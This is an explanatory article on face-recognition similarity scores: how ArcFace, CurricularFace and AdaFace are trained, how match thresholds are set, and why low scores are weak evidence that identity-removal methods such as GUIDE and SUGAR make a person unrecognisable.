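# Face-recognition scores as a measure of whether a person is still recognisable

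## What a face-recognition score measures

A face-recognition score measures how similar two face images are, as computed by a particular neural network called a recogniser. Recognisers are trained on large collections of labelled photographs to tell people apart by their faces. Well-known examples are ArcFace, CurricularFace and AdaFace. The recogniser turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score measures how similar the two lists are. Face unlock on phones, payment checks and access gates use these scores to decide whether two images show the same person.

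Privacy researchers want this score to be low. Some anonymise photographs, and others work on identity removal, which means changing an image or an image generator so that nobody can recognise a given person in the output. They score the output against a real photograph of the person and report a low result as evidence that the identity is gone. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of the anonymisation literature, says the most direct test of privacy is to use a face recogniser as the adversary.

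Suppose a method claims to have removed a person from an image, and its results table shows a face-recognition score of 0.03. Software produced that score without input from anyone who knows the person. How well it indicates whether a friend would still recognise the face depends on what the software did and how closely its results agree with people's judgements.

### From photograph to score

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps. A detector finds the face and marks five landmarks (the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth). Alignment software then rotates, resizes and shifts the photograph to bring those points as close as possible to fixed positions on a template, and cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels. The square leaves out most of the background, as well as the person's clothes and build, which a friend might also use to recognise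 them. The recogniser converts the crop into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The software scales the embedding to length one by dividing each number by the square root of the sum of all the squares. Finally, it takes the inner product of two scaled embeddings by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the results.

The outcome is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, or identity score:

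$$s(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_{512}b_{512}}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here ‖a‖ is the length of embedding a. Suppose photographs A, B and C have the three-number embeddings (2, 1, 2), (1, 2, 2) and (−2, 2, 1). Each has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. For A and B, the products of matching numbers sum to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and dividing by 3 × 3 gives a score of 0.89. For A and C, they sum to −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the score is 0. Doubling A to (4, 2, 4) changes neither score, because it doubles both the sum of the products and the length of A. The score depends only on the directions of the embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

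The score is a cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is not a probability, so a score of 0.5 does not mean an even chance that two images show the same person. In 512 dimensions, nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular, and the cosine of two directions picked at random has a standard deviation of only about 0.044. Two unrelated faces should therefore score slightly above or below zero.

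### Setting the threshold

Verification means comparing an image with one claimed identity and answering yes or no. The system declares a match if the identity score is at or above a threshold. To choose the threshold, engineers score same-person pairs (two images of one person) and different-person pairs (images of two people). The two sets of scores overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The false match rate, also known as the false accept rate, is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

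The usual practice is to choose a tolerable false match rate first, then find the threshold that gives that rate on different-person pairs. With 10 million such pairs and a target of one in a million, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, stress that a threshold this strict depends only on the most confusable pairs. For their recogniser, the median different-person score was about 0.001. One pair in a hundred scored above roughly 0.108 and one in a thousand above 0.15, so 0.03 is quite an ordinary score for two strangers with that recogniser.

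Changing the test faces can move the threshold even when the recogniser stays the same. Dai and colleagues found that about 89% of the people in one large test collection also appeared in their recogniser's training data. They removed those people, and duplicates from the rest, without changing the recogniser. The threshold for one false match in a million rose from 0.339 to 0.527, and the false non-match rate at that false match rate rose from 1.38% to 19.14%.

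Scores for two photographs of the same person also vary. Deng and colleagues' strongest network judged 99.83% of pairs correctly on LFW, a standard test set, but 93.43% on CPLFW, where the two photographs often differ widely in pose. Differences in pose and age pushed the embeddings of one person further apart, so a turned head can produce a low score even when the identity is unchanged.

### The same score as match and non-match

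Published thresholds differ enough that the same score can count as a match under one and not under another. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) calibrated four recognisers on the same 500 photographs. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined the scores of three recognisers and set thresholds from three million different-person pairs. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of low-resolution faces, used ArcFace with a conventional setting. OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, gives a fixed threshold in its tutorial code. The comparison that follows applies each of these thresholds to a score of 0.25.

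| Source | Recogniser | False match rate | Threshold | Verdict on 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | their own network | 1 in 10,000 | 0.195 | match |
| Dai and colleagues | the same network | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.339 | no match |
| Wei and colleagues | three combined | 1 in 1,000 | 0.247 | match |
| Wei and colleagues | the same three | 1 in 10,000 | 0.316 | no match |
| Parlayıcı and colleagues | IR152 | 1 in 100 | 0.179 | match |
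| Parlayıcı and colleagues | IRSE50 | 1 in 100 | 0.271 | no match |
| Parlayıcı and colleagues | MobileFace | 1 in 100 | 0.288 | no match |
| Parlayıcı and colleagues | FaceNet | 1 in 100 | 0.467 | no match |
| *Peepers & Pixels* | ArcFace | 1 in 10,000 | 0.356 | no match |
| OpenCV | the library's own | not stated | 0.363 | no match |

Interpreting a score requires knowing the model as well as the false match rate. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, a score of 0.25 counts as a match under Dai and colleagues' network but not under ArcFace as used in *Peepers & Pixels*. In its guide *Choosing a Face Recognition Model*, InsightFace, the company behind a popular ArcFace software library, gives typical thresholds of 0.30 to 0.45 for its own models at strict settings and tells users to recompute the threshold whenever they change the model.

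The match threshold also depends on how the images are prepared. When Parlayıcı and colleagues shrank the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size, without alignment or cropping, MobileFace's threshold rose from 0.288 to 0.402. Pictures of different people then share background and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike. Yet ten of the thirteen privacy methods they surveyed were evaluated with the same four fixed thresholds, in use since 2021, although the methods prepared their images differently. The fixed threshold for IRSE50 is 0.241, while the calibration on aligned faces gave 0.271, so a score of 0.25 counts as a match under the first and a non-match under the second.

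An entry of 0.03 in a results table is often an average over many images, some of which may score much higher. Wei and colleagues tested TIP-IM, a method that slightly alters the pixels of a photograph to mislead recognisers. They report dissimilarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and their figure for TIP-IM, 0.496, converts to a mean identity score of 0.008. That average is typical of strangers, but it combined high scores with scores below zero that offset them. At a false match rate of one in 100, where about 1% of strangers would match, 14.4% of the altered faces still matched their originals.

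The average score can even rank methods in the wrong order. In the same tests, WeakenDiff lowered the mean score to 0.556, while MI-FGSM left it at 0.732. But with the threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000, WeakenDiff kept only 0.1% of faces from being matched, against 8% for MI-FGSM. The share of images that score below the threshold is a better measure, though it needs to be reported with the threshold used. *Face De-identification* (2024), an earlier survey, lists this share as the successful de-identification rate.

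### Searching a gallery

Identification is a different task from verification. The system searches a gallery of known people for the one whose embedding is closest to that of the given face, without a claimed identity to check. That person ranks first even if their score would fail verification.

A network can score much higher at finding a person in a gallery than at confirming that two images show the same person. Deng and colleagues trained one that accepted only 41.64% of same-person comparisons on IJB-B, a test set with 1,845 people, when they limited false matches to one in 100,000. When it searched a gallery for the same kind of faces, it ranked the right person first 93.20% of the time.

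Degraded images can also fail verification while remaining identifiable in a search. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.495, set on good photographs, to poor ones, and almost none passed. But when ten recognisers all ranked the same person first, that person was the right one 97 to 99% of the time, even for badly degraded images. Verification results alone therefore don't show that a removal method prevents a search from identifying someone.

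A search of a large gallery is also more likely to turn up a high score. Dai and colleagues searched for each of 4,000 faces among some two million others, with the face's own entry masked. Using a public ArcFace network, they found a median best score of 0.396. A score of 0.25, enough for a match in three rows of the table above, would usually rank far from the top of such a list. The same recogniser may therefore need different thresholds for verification and identification.

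### Recognisable to whom

A face can be recognisable in at least four senses: to the recogniser that computed the score, to another machine, to a stranger comparing two pictures, or to someone who knows the person. The score measures the first directly, but it indicates the others only to the extent that separate evidence links them to it.

One recogniser's score is a fairly good but incomplete guide to whether other recognisers can match a face. Wei and colleagues tested ArcFace and AdaFace on the TIP-IM images, at one false match in 100. ArcFace failed to match 93% of the altered faces with their originals, while AdaFace failed on only 76%. A test with ArcFace alone would have missed most of the faces that AdaFace could still match. Wei and colleagues also warn that a test today can't cover recognisers trained later.

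People who don't know a face and face-recognition systems fail on different pictures. *Peepers & Pixels* tested human participants and ArcFace on whether the same pairs of low-resolution faces showed one person or two. With 10 to 30 pixels between the pupils, ArcFace was right at least 95% of the time, far more often than the humans. At 5 pixels it was right 26.6% of the time, worse than both the humans and a coin toss. A failed match on a blurred or tiny face is therefore weak evidence that a person would fail too.

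Face-recognition scores are a less reliable stand-in for human sight when a picture has been deliberately disturbed, as with TIP-IM. Wei and colleagues note that such methods target recognisers and leave the face plainly recognisable to a person. Pictures with a mean score of 0.008 can still be recognisable to a friend, so the 0.03 in the opening question cannot on its own show that a friend would fail to recognise the person. That score is much stronger evidence if the method replaced the whole face, but someone still has to check whether people can recognise the result.

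Human judgements of likeness depend on who makes them. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) argue in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* that a stranger can judge likeness only against the reference pictures supplied, whereas people who know the subject have a much richer memory to draw on. Their benchmark, which comes from a company that sells personalised image generation, lets only the subjects and their acquaintances judge likeness.

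### When no face is found

If the detector does not find a face, no alignment takes place and there is no score. In that case, the example code from InsightFace returns an empty result, and the code from OpenCV stops with an error. Researchers have to decide how to handle the missing score, and their choices differ.

When the detector finds no face in an image, Parlayıcı and colleagues count the image as successfully protected, reasoning that a system cannot match a face it cannot find. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for studying faces in rare diseases, drops such images, so its privacy check used only 4,746 of 4,785 synthetic pictures. Wei and colleagues locate the face and its landmarks once, in the original photograph, and reuse those positions on the altered copy. Every image therefore gets a score, including any in which a system with only the altered copy would have found no face to compare.

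The result depends on how a study counts images in which the detector fails to find a face. Suppose a method alters 100 images, the detector misses the face in 20, and 20 of the other 80 score below the threshold. The method's success rate is 40% if the misses count as removals, 25% if they are excluded, and 20% if they count as failures. The average score can change too. If the 80 scored images average 0.30 and the software enters a zero for each missing score, the reported average will be 0.24.

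Placeholders can also distort a result in the opposite direction. *NAMESAKES* (2026), a study of whether image generators have memorised particular people, used software that returns a black picture when it fails to detect a face. These pictures are identical, so a name that produced only black pictures would have looked like a perfectly memorised face. The study therefore excluded every name for which detection failed on any generated image. Detection failed on less than 1.8% of images in most sets, but on up to 6.6% for made-up and obscure names with one family of generators, so the exclusions affected some sets more than others.

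When a detector finds no face in an anonymised image, the anonymiser may have destroyed the face or the detector may have overlooked it. *StyleGAN as a Utility-Preserving Face De-identification Method* (2022) reports that a commercial detector found no face in 0.6% of the images from one anonymiser and 1.1% from another. A check by eye confirmed that those images contained no face, so nobody could have recognised one. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) found that commercial services do not all detect the same faces, and kept only the images in which every service had found one. This makes the comparison between services fair, but doing the same in a test of identity removal would discard the images that most need checking by eye. If a paper reports the number of undetected faces and the success rate with and without them, readers can see how much of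 the claimed removal comes from the detector finding no face.

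## How ArcFace and CurricularFace are trained

ArcFace and CurricularFace are training losses, which are formulas for how badly a network did on a training photograph. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. Engineers can use the same loss with different networks and different photographs, so two recognisers both called ArcFace may give different scores to the same pair of faces. Both losses start from a classification task, in which the network picks the right person for each photograph from a fixed list.

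### From naming people to comparing them

Suppose the training photographs show n people. The network turns each photograph into an embedding x. A last layer holds another list of 512 numbers for each person, W₁ to Wₙ, and training adjusts these lists along with the rest of the network. Deng and colleagues describe each list as a kind of centre for that person's photographs. The layer takes the inner product of x with every centre, which gives n numbers. The softmax function turns these into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each number and divides the result by the total over all n people. If y is the right person, the loss is minus the logarithm of that person's probability:

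$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\log\frac{e^{W_y\cdot x}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{W_j\cdot x}}$$

Once the right person's centre has the largest inner product with the embedding, the network can lower this loss just by making the embedding longer. That doesn't change the identity score, which depends only on the embedding's direction. ArcFace therefore scales every centre to length one and every embedding to a fixed length s. The inner product becomes s cos θⱼ, where θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and the centre of person j.

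Deng and colleagues set the multiplier s to 64. Without it, the loss could never get close to zero, because with 85,000 people in the training set, the model would give the right person a probability of only 0.003% even if the photograph's vector pointed exactly at that person's centre (cosine 1) and was at right angles to all the others (cosine 0).

After training, engineers discard the centres and keep the network. Users then compare its embeddings of two photographs, often of people who were not in the training data. The identity score is a by-product of training the network to name people, and it works because photographs close to the same centre are also close to one another.

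### The ArcFace margin

ArcFace makes the classification task harder by adding a fixed angle m, the margin, to the angle between the embedding and the right centre:

$$L_{\text{ArcFace}}=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The margin applies only during training and only to the right person, y. Deng and colleagues chose m = 0.5 radians (about 28.6 degrees) after trying values from 0.4 to 0.55.

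A photograph's embedding might lie 60 degrees from the right person's centre and have a cosine of 0.3 with the closest wrong centre. Without the margin, the cosine with the right centre is 0.50. Multiplying both cosines by 64 gives 32 for the right centre and 19.2 for the wrong one, so the loss is about 0.000003 and training has almost nothing left to correct. With the margin, the angle to the right centre counts as 88.6 degrees, and its cosine falls to about 0.02. The right centre's scaled value is then 1.5, still compared with 19.2, and the loss rises to about 17.7. To match the wrong centre's value with the margin applied, the embedding would have to move to within about 44 degrees of the right centre.

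The margin therefore keeps pulling photographs of one person together well after ordinary classification would have stopped. Deng and colleagues observed that angles to the correct centre fell from around 90 degrees at the start of training to around 30 degrees at the end. At 30 degrees, even the reduced cosine is 0.52, well above 0.3, so the pull has nearly vanished.

Adding ArcFace's margin to the same scaled softmax reduced the average angle between a photograph and its person's average embedding from 50.5 to 38.5 degrees for people in the training set, and increased the average angle to the nearest other person from 59.2 to 65.8 degrees. On the LFW test set, the angle within a person fell from 34.0 to 28.1 degrees, but the angle to the nearest other person hardly changed (65.6 against 66.6 degrees), so the gain there came mostly from placing photographs of the same person closer together.

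### CurricularFace and the hard wrong identities

ArcFace leaves the cosines of the wrong people as they are. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CurricularFace*, keep ArcFace's margin but adjust the cosine of any wrong person who scores too high. A wrong identity j counts as hard if its cosine exceeds cos(θ_y + m), the reduced cosine of the right person. The loss becomes:

$$L_{\text{Curricular}}=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\,N(t,\cos\theta_j)}}$$

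$$N(t,\cos\theta_j)=\begin{cases}\cos\theta_j & \text{if } \cos\theta_j\le\cos(\theta_y+m)\\ (t+\cos\theta_j)\cos\theta_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The parameter t starts at zero. It is a running average of the cosines between photographs and their own centres, so it grows as the network improves.

In the example above, the wrong identity with a cosine of 0.3 is hard, because 0.3 is more than 0.02. CurricularFace changes this cosine to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 at the start of training, when t = 0, and to 1.1 × 0.3 = 0.33 late in training, when t = 0.8. These changes have a large effect because the loss multiplies the cosine by 64 and then takes an exponential. Compared with ArcFace, the wrong identity's term in the sum is nearly 700,000 times smaller at t = 0 and about seven times larger at t = 0.8. The term becomes larger than ArcFace's once t passes 0.7. For a wrong identity with a cosine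 of 0.5, this happens once t passes 0.5, so the closest lookalikes get extra weight first.

CurricularFace delays its emphasis on hard cases because almost everything is hard for an untrained network, and stressing hard cases from the start can stop training from converging. Huang and colleagues tested this by fixing t. On CFP-FP, which pairs frontal with profile photographs, accuracy was 95.90% with t fixed at 0, 96.66% at 0.7 and 93.94% at 1. Letting t grow gave 96.96%, so a well-chosen constant provided most of the improvement over t = 1. With a small network built for phones, ArcFace's training broke down at a margin of 0.5, while CurricularFace reached 99.25% accuracy on LFW.

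### Training photographs and wrong labels

The best-known versions of ArcFace and CurricularFace were both trained on MS1MV2, which contains 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. MS1MV2 is a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity pictures from the web whose creator later withdrew it. Both recognisers were also trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has half a million images of about 10,000 people, for smaller experiments.

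Collections like these start with a list of names and whatever an image search returns for each, so many labels are wrong. Deng and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that 47 to 54% of the raw MS-Celeb-1M images are noise, compared with 9 to 13% for CASIA-WebFace. Labelling errors can affect the scores in two ways. A picture of one person filed under another's name produces a large loss, so training pulls the two people's faces together. When one person is filed under two names, training pushes that person's photographs apart.

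To handle mislabelled photographs, ArcFace can be trained with several centres for each person instead of one, so that a photograph only has to be close to one of them. Most correct pictures gather around a main centre, and many wrong ones gather around the others. In the raw MS-Celeb-1M images, 38.5% of the pictures were noise. With three centres per person, noisy pictures around the main centres made up only 12.4% of the collection. The side centres were then dropped, pictures far from the main centre were removed, and the model was trained again from scratch. However, about 4% of the pictures were correct but had gathered around side centres. In CASIA-WebFace, the pictures at side centres included profiles and partly covered faces. Automatic cleaning may therefore remove some of the unusual views that a recogniser could learn most from.

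Cleaning by hand has a different problem, which is that borderline pictures are very hard to sort for someone who does not know the person. Deng and colleagues therefore chose annotators by ethnicity when they prepared MS1MV2. The labels that define identity for the recogniser depend partly on the judgement of annotators who do not know the people pictured.

CurricularFace and newer losses do not solve the problem of mislabelled photographs. A mislabelled photograph is far from the centre for the person it is labelled as and close to someone else's, so it looks like a hard example. Huang and colleagues leave the effect of such noise to future work.

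### Poor images and AdaFace

Some training pictures are so blurred or dark that nobody could recognise the person. A network can still lower its loss on them by using the colour of the clothes or the resolution of the image instead of the face. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) introduced a loss that gives such pictures less weight.

To estimate image quality, AdaFace uses the length of the embedding before scaling. On about 1,500 training images, this length had a correlation of 0.52 with a standard measure of image quality. AdaFace converts it to a quality value q between −1 (poor) and 1 (good), and replaces ArcFace's cos(θ_y + m) with:

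$$\cos(\theta_y-mq)-m(q+1)$$

For a poor image, with q = −1, AdaFace is exactly ArcFace. For a good one, the angular part of the margin changes sign, which shifts the training effort towards difficult images. With the paper's margin of 0.4, a very hard image might lie 110 degrees from its own centre. AdaFace then multiplies the learning signal, relative to a loss without a margin, by 0.78 if the image is poor and by 1.06 if it is good. At 60 degrees, the poor image has the larger factor, 1.15 compared with 0.70 for the good one.

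AdaFace's advantage over CurricularFace shows up mainly on low-quality images. When both were trained on the same photographs, AdaFace averaged 97.19% and CurricularFace 97.16% on five sets of good-quality pictures. On TinyFace, a set of very small faces, AdaFace ranked the right person first 68.21% of the time, against 63.68% for CurricularFace.

Embedding length carries information about image quality, but the identity score discards it. A low score can therefore mean either a ruined picture or a clear picture of somebody else. If an identity-removal method blurs its output, reporting the embedding length or another quality measure beside the score would help to tell the two apart.

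### Benchmark results from 2018 to 2026

On LFW, CurricularFace scored 99.80%, almost the same as the original 2018 ArcFace, so that test was too easy to separate them. On MegaFace, a search among a million other photographs, ArcFace ranked the right person first 81.03% of the time and CurricularFace 81.26%. Deng and colleagues checked the test set by hand and found many wrong labels. With the errors corrected, the figures rose to 98.35% and 98.71%, so mistakes in the test had caused most of the apparent failures.

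IJB-C, a test with 3,531 people in photographs and video frames of mixed quality, leaves more room for improvement. The figures below are the percentages of same-person comparisons each recogniser accepted at a false match rate of one in 10,000. The first two come from the original papers, the next three from Kim and colleagues, and the rest from *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025). The LVFace recogniser, from ByteDance, uses a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The other entries use a conventional network with about 100 layers.

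| Loss or recogniser | Training photographs | Accepted on IJB-C |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | MS1MV2 | 95.6% |
| CurricularFace | MS1MV2 | 96.1% |
| AdaFace | MS1MV2 | 96.89% |
| ArcFace | WebFace4M | 97.16% |
| AdaFace | WebFace4M | 97.39% |
| ArcFace | Glint360K | 96.89% |
| AdaFace | Glint360K | 97.19% |
| LVFace, medium | Glint360K | 97.70% |
| LVFace, large | WebFace42M | 98.06% |

Changing the training photographs often affects accuracy more than changing the loss. ArcFace trained on WebFace4M does better than AdaFace trained on MS1MV2, even though AdaFace does better when both use the same data. Dai and colleagues cite a larger effect at the stricter setting of one false match in 100,000, where the false non-match rate was 9.88% after training on MS1MV2 and 2.98% after training on WebFace42M, which has 42.5 million images of two million people. *ExpFace* (2025) proposed a new margin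 loss and trained it on WebFace4M, but the new loss still came second to ArcFace on IJB-C at one false match in 10,000.

In March 2025, LVFace ranked first among academic entries in MFR-Ongoing, a continuing public contest. It scored 98.49% on the contest's multiracial test, a third of a percentage point more than the next recogniser in You and colleagues' comparison. When both were trained on the same photographs, LVFace missed 2.30% of same-person comparisons on IJB-C, while ArcFace missed 3.11%. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) lists LVFace and TopoFR among the recent academic leaders and calls ArcFace the standard open baseline. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) introduced another loss that takes image quality into account. It reached 96.58% on IJB-C, which is higher than the older ArcFace and CurricularFace results used for comparison but lower than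 the result for ArcFace trained on WebFace4M.

Commercial systems compete in tests run by NIST, the US standards institute. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a biometrics company, announced in August that it ranked first in most of NIST's search tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer errors in searches of border photographs than its 2025 entry made. Privacy papers that test only against ArcFace therefore use a respectable recogniser that is several years behind the best.

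### How much resemblance the embeddings keep

The only information about people in either loss formula is whether a centre belongs to the right person. Neither formula includes a measure of how much two people look alike, so identical twins with separate labels count as two different people, just as a toddler and a pensioner do.

The losses push hardest to separate people who look alike. In the sum over wrong identities, a lookalike with a cosine of 0.3 has a term about 200 million times as large as that of a person with a cosine of 0. Nearly all the pressure to separate therefore falls on the lookalike, and CurricularFace increases it late in training. If two strangers are already far apart, an angle of 95 rather than 85 degrees between them makes almost no difference to the loss.

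Some resemblance still survives, because the network represents new faces using features it learned from the faces it was trained on. Deng and colleagues' figures for LFW are slight evidence of this. The nearest other person was on average 66.6 degrees away, a cosine of about 0.40. If the directions for several thousand people were random, the nearest would be about 80 degrees away. Faces therefore do cluster, though perhaps as much by age, sex or photographic style as by what a friend would call a likeness.

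The embedding also contains a good deal of visual detail. In 2021, Deng and colleagues reconstructed plausible faces from ArcFace embeddings using only the trained recogniser and no separate image generator. But the cosine doesn't necessarily weigh that detail the way a person would.

*Finding your Lookalike* (Sadovnik, Gharbi and colleagues, 2018) compared human judgements of resemblance with distances in the embedding space of VGG-Face, an older recogniser trained by ordinary classification. Online workers chose which of two pairs of strangers looked more alike. When one pair was much closer than the other in the embedding space, the workers' choices nearly always matched the distances. When both pairs were fairly close, agreement fell to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The 66% covers only comparisons on which at least eight of ten workers gave the same answer, so disagreement among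 the workers can't explain much of the shortfall.

A margin could have made this better or worse, and there is little direct evidence on ArcFace. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) compared scores from ArcFace and two similar recognisers with those from a separate network built to measure facial similarity, and found little correlation. Because the comparison was with another network, it doesn't establish how well any of these scores agree with people's judgements.

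Identity removal depends on low scores, where the measure is weak. A low score may be decent evidence that two faces do not look broadly alike, but comparing low scores is a much less reliable way to tell which of two altered faces looks more like the original person, especially to somebody who knows that person.

### When two recognisers make the same mistake

Papers often report scores from two or three recognisers to show that a result does not depend on any one of them. A second recogniser adds less the more often it fails on the same faces as the first. Suppose each of two recognisers misses 30% of the faces that are still recognisable. If their errors are independent, both miss 9% of those faces, but if they fail on exactly the same faces, both miss 30% and the second recogniser adds nothing.

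ArcFace, CurricularFace and AdaFace are the usual choices. Their MS1MV2 versions were trained on the same celebrity photos, with the same wrong labels, so a kind of face that is rare in MS1MV2 is rare in the training data of all three. They also use the same face alignment, crop size and type of network, and their loss functions are similar.

*LBFTI* (2026), a study of how to rebuild a face from its embedding, provides indirect evidence of the overlap. It reconstructed LFW faces from ArcFace embeddings and tested them at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000. In the harder of two tests, ArcFace accepted 95.1% of the rebuilt faces, and ElasticFace, which was not used in the reconstruction, accepted 94.1%. ElasticFace therefore largely accepts as identity what ArcFace encodes as identity. The agreement has limits, though. Across all seven recognisers in the study, nearly all the acceptance rates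 in that test were above 60%, which leaves room for real differences between recognisers. The TIP-IM images described earlier, many of which fooled ArcFace but not AdaFace, also suggest such differences.

Some people appear in both the training and test data. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 2,009 people who are in both LFW and MS1MV2, more than a third of everyone in LFW. They found that training on people who are also in the test set raised accuracy on LFW and related tests by 0.44 points on average. Six margin losses trained on MS1MV2 differed by only 0.17 points on such tests, so the overlap could easily hide or create a difference between them. Another study they cite found that a recogniser ranked the right person first for 79.7% of photographs of people it had trained on and 75.7% of photographs of other people. The recogniser used in a removal test on a famous actor may therefore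 have trained on that actor, and the result may not hold for a private person.

A second recogniser is more informative if it uses a different network and, above all, was trained on different photographs. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* used four recognisers, including ArcFace and LVFace, so that its conclusions would not depend on just one. But recognisers with different names can share training photographs. The ArcFace release in that study was trained on Glint360K, and You et al. trained versions of LVFace on the same collection. A paper that reports scores from several recognisers should therefore state which photographs each was trained on.

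## Removing identities from a face generator: GUIDE and SUGAR

A face generator can redraw people who never appeared in its training data. Given one photograph, software can find the settings that make the generator reproduce that face, and can then change the expression or viewing angle. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, introduced a method called GUIDE to prevent this for chosen people. Given a single photograph of a person, GUIDE aims to change the generator so that it no longer reproduces that person but leaves everyone else's face as it was. The paper's main evidence that GUIDE works is a set of CurricularFace scores close to zero.

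### Redirecting a face past the average

Most of the experiments used EG3D, a generator trained on FFHQ, a large collection of portraits from the photo site Flickr. EG3D turns a latent code, a list of numbers that determines the face, into a 3D representation of a head and renders it from a chosen camera position. An inversion network estimates the latent code that would reproduce a given photograph. Together, the two networks can reconstruct people who were never in the training data, so deleting someone's pictures from that data does not protect them.

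GUIDE retrains the generator so that the person's latent code produces a different face. The simplest replacement would be the average face, which the generator draws from the average of all latent codes. But someone whose code is already close to the average would hardly change. GUIDE therefore starts at the person's code, moves in a straight line to the average and continues for a fixed distance beyond it:

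$$w_t=\bar{w}-d\,\frac{w_u-\bar{w}}{\lVert w_u-\bar{w}\rVert}$$

Here w_u is the person's code, w̄ is the average code and w_t is the code of the replacement face. Seo and colleagues set the distance d to 30, so the replacement is at least 30 units from the person's code, even for an average-looking person. It is 35 units away for a person 5 units from the average, and 50 units away for a person 20 units from the average. Replacement pictures tended to break down when their codes were 50 or more units beyond the average.

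Training then adjusts the generator in 1,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. One loss makes the person's code produce the replacement face. A second does the same for nearby codes, because a slightly different code would otherwise give a recognisable likeness. A third keeps the pictures from other, randomly chosen codes close to what they were before training.

The first two losses include an identity loss computed with ArcFace. Seo and colleagues cite the 2019 ArcFace paper for this term in both *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* and its supplement. They evaluated GUIDE with CurricularFace, which is a different recogniser from the one used in training but closely related to it.

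GUIDE's identity loss rewards resemblance to the replacement face but does not directly penalise resemblance to the person being removed. The loss also seems to contribute little to the low scores. In *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, cutting its weight to a tenth barely changed the score (0.033 instead of 0.030), and raising the weight tenfold worsened the score to 0.105. The choice of replacement face matters more. Moving it from the average face to a point beyond the average lowered the score from 0.12 to 0.02 on the same photographs.

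### What GUIDE's score compares

Seo and colleagues generate one picture from the person's latent code before changing the generator and another from the same code afterwards. The identity score is the CurricularFace similarity between the two pictures. Both pictures are generated, so the score does not involve the real photograph. If the first picture was a poor likeness, there was less to remove, and the score would not reflect this.

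Seo and colleagues tested three kinds of face. Random faces are generated from random latent codes and don't belong to real people. In-domain faces come from FFHQ, the dataset the generator was trained on. Out-of-domain faces come from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs that the generator was not trained on. CelebA-HQ has several pictures of each person, so the researchers could remove someone using one photograph and then test the generator on the others.

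| Faces tested | Average face as replacement | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| In-domain | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Out-of-domain, photograph used for removal | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Out-of-domain, other photographs of the same people | 0.28 | 0.17 |

GUIDE scores 0.03 on the photograph used for removal and 0.17 on other photographs of the same person. The second figure is the most relevant to privacy, because anyone who wants to misuse a face will probably have a different photograph from the one used for removal. With Dai and colleagues' recogniser, fewer than one pair of strangers in a thousand scored as high as 0.17. GUIDE's scores come from a different recogniser, CurricularFace, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the likeness survived in pictures made from other photographs.

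The 0.17 is also an average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the standard deviation is across individual pictures and their scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one picture in six scored above 0.25.

### SUGAR and the people who should stay

GUIDE removes one person. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *SUGAR* that using it to remove many people damages the faces of those who did not ask to be removed. As the number of removals grows, the remaining faces drift towards a common, average-looking one.

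SUGAR trains a small extra network to choose a replacement for each person. The training favours replacements whose 3D features stay close to the original but whose final picture looks different, as measured by an identity loss and a general measure of visual difference. It also penalises changes to the parts of the generator that matter most for neighbouring faces. The aim is a plausible different person who still has something in common with the original, and the replacement can keep things like glasses, hair and skin colour. SUGAR's identity score should therefore be higher than GUIDE's.

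The table gives average CurricularFace scores on FFHQ faces from Nguyen and colleagues' own runs of both methods. A good method should have low scores for removed faces and high scores for retained ones.

| People removed | GUIDE, removed | GUIDE, retained | SUGAR, removed | SUGAR, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
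| 20 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 50 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

GUIDE has the best score on removed faces in every row. With 50 people removed, it scores −0.04, against 0.24 for SUGAR. But GUIDE's retained faces score only 0.01 at that point, so almost nobody the generator was supposed to keep is still recognisable. A generator that drew the same stranger for every code would also get excellent removal scores.

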